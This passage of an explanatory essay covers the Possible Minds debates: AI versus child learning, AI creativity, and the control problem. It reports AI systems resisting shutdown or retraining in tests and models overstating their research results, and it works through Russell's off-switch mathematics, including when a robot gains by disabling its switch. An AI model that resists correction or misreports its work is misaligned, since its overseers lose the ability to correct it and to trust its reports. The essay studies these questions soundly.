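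Human adults did much better when they ran the tests themselves, with 69% identifying the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched someone else's tests. In a third group, who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, only 12% succeeded. So adults who can experiment are better at learning unusual rules than the 2014 experiment suggested.

GPT-5, now more than a year old, solved 92% of its trials, well above the average adult's 67%, so Samiei and colleagues are too modest when they say that the best models "approach" human performance. The six best adults still did better than GPT-5. They made no mistakes and needed 8.5 tests on average, while GPT-5 needed 10.4 in the trials it solved. The 24 trials were six puzzles repeated four times, so the exact percentage doesn't mean much, and no children took part. But a model that learned largely from text can now choose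 its own experiments and find an unusual rule, which answers one of Gopnik's main complaints about the AI of 2019, at least on a puzzle of this size.

Models do much worse with pictures. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual questions that need hardly any language. Adults got 94.1% right, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%. On questions about following tangled lines from one end to the other, adults scored 89.5% and Gemini 13.2%. On a smaller set of questions also given to 80 children, most of the leading models scored below the average three-year-old, as The Decoder reported, and Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but smaller gap. Children aged six and seven scored 95, and GPT-5 scored 67.

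Later models have passed Gemini's BabyVision score, but the weakness remains. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, June 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. GPT 5.3 answered every maths question in the comparison correctly, but every model performed roughly at chance when asked which of two shapes was a rotated copy and which was a mirror image. Tan and colleagues shrank the images and limited the length of the answers, which may have held the strongest models back a little. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Harris's idea that an ability is superhuman as soon as it is automated, because machine vision has been a commercial product for years and parts of it are still worse than a child's.

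Robots have made real progress in handling objects. Six months after the episode, OpenAI showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, although it dropped or fumbled the cube four times out of five on the hardest scrambles. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, though they made a fair number of mistakes. When 1X began taking orders for a household robot that October, it planned to have people operate the robot remotely for chores it couldn't do itself. Gopnik said the same month that there was still "a giant gap" between language models and robotics. A good robot could probably have played Addy chess by then, but somebody else would have had to invent the game.

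### Where new ideas come from

Harris doubted that human creativity is as special as Gopnik thinks. He said that people mostly recombine what is already in their minds, and that a machine could do that too. Gopnik answered that this only looks true in hindsight. Once somebody has had a good idea, anyone can see which old ideas went into it, but nobody sees all the other combinations the person had to pass over. The arithmetic supports her, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five ideas from a stock of 100, and nearly all of them are useless.

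But if the difficulty is in the search, machines may be able to do it, and in 2026 they did. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the example is extremely quick to check but brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Gopnik described almost exactly this situation to Harris, in which an answer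 that was hard to find looks easy afterwards.

These results refute any claim that AI cannot produce new ideas. They don't answer her point about goals, because people had set both problems decades earlier. Machines have done less well when they had to work out by experiment what was worth trying. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

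One test with one method can't show a general limit. Still, the contrast with mathematics makes sense. A proof is either right or wrong, and a program can check it at little expense. A training experiment takes time and money, and its result may be ambiguous, so a researcher needs good judgment about which experiments to run. If Gopnik is right, children's play may be practice for that kind of judgment. But nobody has shown that a machine needs a childhood to learn it.

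### Libraries and kittens

Gopnik now thinks it is a mistake to ask how intelligent large models are. In a 2025 article in *Science* with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, she argued that these models are a "cultural technology", like writing, print or libraries, which lets people use what other people have learned. She had already suggested this in her 2019 essay, where she pointed out that people had chosen and labelled the cat pictures that networks learned from, and that Google Translate relied on millions of human translations.

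The economist Tyler Cowen challenged her on this in October 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. He said the article ignored reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and could already prove theorems and solve economics problems he had just made up. Gopnik replied that these models had picked up patterns of reasoning from human text and were reproducing them. She asked him whether he or the Berkeley library knows more, and added that nobody thinks a legal code is a lawyer, even though it holds more law than any lawyer does.

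Cowen has the better of this exchange, since no library has ever disproved a conjecture. Gopnik's account also leaves out an important part of how companies make reasoning models. After learning from human text, the models attempt huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. They therefore learn some things through their own trial and error, much as AlphaZero learned chess. Gopnik told Cowen that she would be impressed if systems designed experiments that revealed something nobody around them knew. He said they were already doing so in biology, and she didn't address the example.

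Gopnik's argument against the idea of general intelligence is stronger. In a lecture for Berkeley Talks, she argues that human intelligence is a collection of different abilities for exploring, exploiting and caring for others, and that their strength varies with age. Some of these abilities interfere with each other, so nobody could have all of them at full strength at once. A model that proves Erdős wrong but can't follow a tangled line is hard to place on a single scale from toddler to genius.

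The comparison with print also holds up better against Cowen's objections than Gopnik's claims about originality do, because it is mainly about effects on society, and print changed the world without learning anything. Gopnik told Cowen that a kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent, but that getting one probably won't change the world much.

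## Can people keep control of machines more capable than themselves?

Russell fears that people will give the wrong objective to a machine that is very good at achieving it. His fear applies whatever the machine is made of, and even if it can't think up goals of its own. His essay for the anthology, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", takes its title from Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be quite sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. In Long Now's *The purpose that we put into the machine*, from the February 2019 evening on the book, Russell adds, "otherwise we're toast".

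Mistakes are likely because a stated objective leaves out nearly everything else that people care about. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Russell gives the example of a passenger who asks for a ride to the airport. If an earthquake has brought down the Bay Bridge, the passenger doesn't want a 200-mile detour that gets them there an hour after the flight has left. A human driver knows when to give up, but a machine with the fixed objective of reaching the airport would keep going as long as any route remained.

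Such a machine also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Russell likes to put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot sent to fetch coffee would have this reason even without a survival instinct, because it must stay on to finish the task. According to the summary of his essay in *Possible Minds*, the motive of superintelligent machines to preserve themselves "may be insuperable". This is a large part of the *control problem*, which is how to make sure that machines more capable than people act in people's interests and stay open to correction.

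The argument applies only to machines that plan in the real world and represent the fact that they have an off switch. AlphaZero had the objective of winning at chess, but it represented only the board, so it could not plan to avoid being switched off. Language models now meet both conditions at least roughly, and some have resisted shutdown or retraining in tests.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

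In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, but it should start out unsure what those are and learn about them from what people do. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he compares this with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, one of which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Russell thinks that law is unnecessary, since a robot that serves people already has a reason to stay in working order as long as it is useful to them.

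An *assistance game* is his mathematical model of this arrangement. A person and a machine share the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it, so the machine has to infer this from her behaviour. She can also choose her behaviour to inform the machine. In Russell's example, Harriet values a paper clip at *θ* and a staple at 1 − *θ*, and as far as the robot knows, *θ* could be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. It then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If *θ* is 0.53, Harriet would make two paper clips if there were no robot. But the robot would take that as a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.53, or about 49. Her best choice is to make one of each, which shows the robot that her preference is weak. It then makes 50 of each, and the total value is 51.

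The off switch works in much the same way. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to Harriet with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 8 = −2. If it shuts itself down, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and leaves the switch to Harriet, who knows what she wants, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by keeping the switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, proves that whatever the numbers, the robot never loses by deferring to a person who decides rationally, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

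People aren't always rational, though. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, with a 1% chance that it is worth −20, and Harriet makes the wrong choice one time in ten. Acting at once is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7. Deferring is worth only about 8.9, because she will sometimes block a good action. The robot therefore does better by disabling the switch unless her error rate is below about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off.

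They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring is

Δ = *σ*² · E[*π*′] − |*μ*| · Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow an action as it gets better for her, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when Δ is positive. The robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgement therefore favour deference, while a strong expectation that the action is good or bad counts against it. As the robot learns, *σ*² shrinks, so its reason to defer is weakest when it thinks it has little left to learn.

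That is fine if the robot is right but dangerous if it is confident and wrong, and the model offers no protection against the second case. Designers could keep the robot artificially unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, and that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but that uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee it will.

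Learning preferences from behaviour is difficult for the same reason. In *If We Succeed*, a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell points out that a machine that assumed people never make mistakes might watch a chess player lose and conclude that the player wanted to lose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows for mistakes in the assistance game by having the robot treat both the person's preferences and her degree of rationality as unknown. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play brilliantly. To tell which, the machine needs someone to give it the right assumptions about how people make mistakes.

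### From two paper clips to Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person builds a house, and an assistant that hasn't seen the plan tries to help. The assistant's program extends AlphaZero with a neural network that predicts the person's next actions and the likely reward.

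With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper built about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it responded to correction. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one extra block, it removed the others.

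This is a success for Russell's approach, and it looks like the behaviour he wants from more powerful machines. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with a simulated user who has a hidden task and a second model that judges whether the assistant completed it. But somebody has to write down the hidden task. In Minecraft, the programmers had the exact plan of every house and could reward the assistant for matching it. Nobody has such a plan for what people want from a superhuman machine, so training one this way would again run into the problem of specifying the objective.

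Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, have also advanced the theory. Their *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. Even with ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. They give fast algorithms that, in the long run, score at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have scored, and prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

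These are the first guarantees of their kind, but they require strong conditions. The person has to follow an algorithm too, and the assistant has to see the reward after each round. The person's preferences can change, but not in response to anything the assistant does. The guarantees therefore don't cover a machine that gradually changes what people want, as Russell thinks social media does.

### Dyson's case against control

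Dyson told Harris that he doesn't believe people can control real AI. One of his reasons is that terrible things have happened because somebody wanted them, so a machine that faithfully does what people want is no protection against people who want something terrible. That is true, but other disasters were unintended. Climate change, for example, was a side effect of people getting the electricity and petrol they wanted, and one of Russell's badly specified machines might cause harm in a similar way.

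Russell accepts much of this. In *If We Succeed* he imagines a "Dr. Evil" who removes the safety features from an AI system, and he says the world's record with malware gives no grounds for optimism about stopping him. Russell's machine is supposed to serve everyone's preferences, not just its owner's, but he says how to weigh one person's interests against another's is still unsolved.

Dyson also argued that you can't control something that has no program. But people have long controlled horses, and more or less controlled rivers, without programming either. An assistance game puts conditions on how a machine behaves and doesn't require its knowledge to be stored as code. Dyson is right that a machine without a readable program is harder to check. Russell made the related point to 80,000 Hours that many systems trained by reward contain no representation of their objective, so they could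 never represent any uncertainty about whether it was the right one.

Dyson's most technical argument comes from Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no general method can predict what every program will do. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete your files, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes the files if the answer is "never", and otherwise does nothing. The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it answered, so no such checker can exist.

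People can still prove things about particular programs. A program whose only instruction is "print 7", for example, clearly won't delete a file. In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Russell notes that engineers now routinely verify chip designs before making the chips. Turing's theorem also doesn't prevent engineers from choosing to build only the kind of program they know how to verify, just as they build only bridges whose loads they can calculate.

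Dyson's objection is much stronger as a practical one about learned systems. In 2017 a Stanford group proved some safety properties of neural networks designed to stop aircraft from colliding, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons, and today's language models are vastly larger. Worse, "be good for people" is much harder to state mathematically than "don't advise a turn towards the other aircraft". Russell's theorems show that a machine would defer if it solved the right assistance game with the right assumptions about people, but they can't show that a particular network meets those conditions. He predicted in 2022 that within a decade AI would move back towards systems made of separate, well-defined parts, which would be easier to verify, but so far it has moved the other way. Dyson wrote that our relationship with true AI "will always be a matter of faith, not proof". He was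 wrong about "always", or at least had no argument for it, but he described the AI of 2026 fairly well.

Harris worried that a harmful AGI is easier to build than a safe one. A safe AGI has to meet all the requirements of an AGI and some difficult extra ones, so a company in a hurry is likely to finish the unsafe kind first. Customers put some pressure on companies toward safety, since few people want to buy an assistant that ignores them. But they can only judge the behaviour they see, and an unsafe machine can still be very pleasant to use.

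Dyson answered that people once lived among powers they didn't control, and could do so again. He may be right, but this isn't very reassuring. People often died in the floods and epidemics they couldn't control, and machines more capable than people might also plan ways around our defenses, which floods and epidemics can't do.

### Gopnik and the circuit breaker

Gopnik took a middle position. She told Harris that AI is already dangerous, as electricity was before circuit breakers, and that it calls for a familiar kind of regulation. Early electrical wiring burned down many buildings. Insurers and engineers studied the fires and wrote codes for safe wiring without first having to settle whether electricity threatened human survival.

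This is a sensible way to treat most of what can go wrong with AI, but the analogy depends on accidents being small enough to learn from. After a house fire, people can investigate the cause and make other houses safer, but they might not get a second attempt with a machine they can no longer switch off. Gopnik thinks such machines are far away, so for her the objection isn't urgent. Russell thinks it is urgent, but he too wants regulation of a familiar kind. He often cites nuclear power, where an operator has to satisfy the regulator that a meltdown is extremely unlikely before starting the plant. The main difference is that Gopnik's model lets people add circuit breakers as they learn, while Russell's requires evidence of safety first.

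### Did an algorithm break democracy?

Russell and Dyson both think social media is already a machine out of control, but they describe it differently. In *Human Compatible*, the machine is the software that chooses what each person sees. Its objective is to maximise clicks, and Russell writes that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the software makes people more extreme. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and "potentially the end of the European Union and NATO". He was less careful on stage. According to *The Long Now Panel on Possible Minds*, he said the algorithm "has destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy" with 50 lines of code.

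Dyson sees the whole network as the machine, and describes it much like his traffic map. In his example, someone at a small college gives out free copies of a simple program that tracks people's relationships, and the map of their social lives becomes their social lives, with nobody in charge. The objection to the traffic map applies here too. Facebook, which he seems to have in mind, could change its own rules, as it did in January 2018 when it began to favour posts from friends and family. Russell's account is more useful here because it suggests changing what the software maximises.

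His account of how the harm happens is less well supported. Software will learn to change people only if its training rewards it for clicks that come much later. A program trained only to predict your next click isn't rewarded for making you more predictable next month. Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, showed in simulations in 2022 that a recommender trained for long-term engagement can learn to shift its users' preferences. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened on a real platform.

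Experiments on real users have found modest effects or none. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reported that seeing fewer hostile political posts on X for ten days made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved some users' opinions to the right, and that switching the ranking off for people who already had it did not move their opinions back.

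So ranking can change what people think, and some of the change may last. These experiments ran for weeks or months and altered only a few people's feeds, so they could miss a slow effect on a whole society. Still, they provide nowhere near enough evidence for Russell's claim about democracy, and NATO has admitted Finland and Sweden since he made it.

### What training carries over

The companies that make language models have not adopted assistance games. They train their models to behave well and hope that the good behaviour carries over to situations they didn't try. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that it sometimes does. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents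 about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the score on that test but didn't improve results in separate audits.

Teaching reasons worked better than drilling answers, which is encouraging. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Engineers who rely on such training need to know in advance what will generalize, but at present they mostly find out by testing.

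OpenAI has moved closer to Russell's language. Since October 2026, its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, has rested on faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of it. An instruction is then evidence of what somebody wants, as it is in an assistance game, and a model that treated instructions this way would not drive 200 miles to miss a flight. In Russell's mathematics, however, the uncertainty that makes a machine defer is part of its decision procedure, whereas the Model Spec is a document that OpenAI still has to train models to follow.

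Russell remains worried. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He said the statement only asked for adequate safety measures from developers who themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, he told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".
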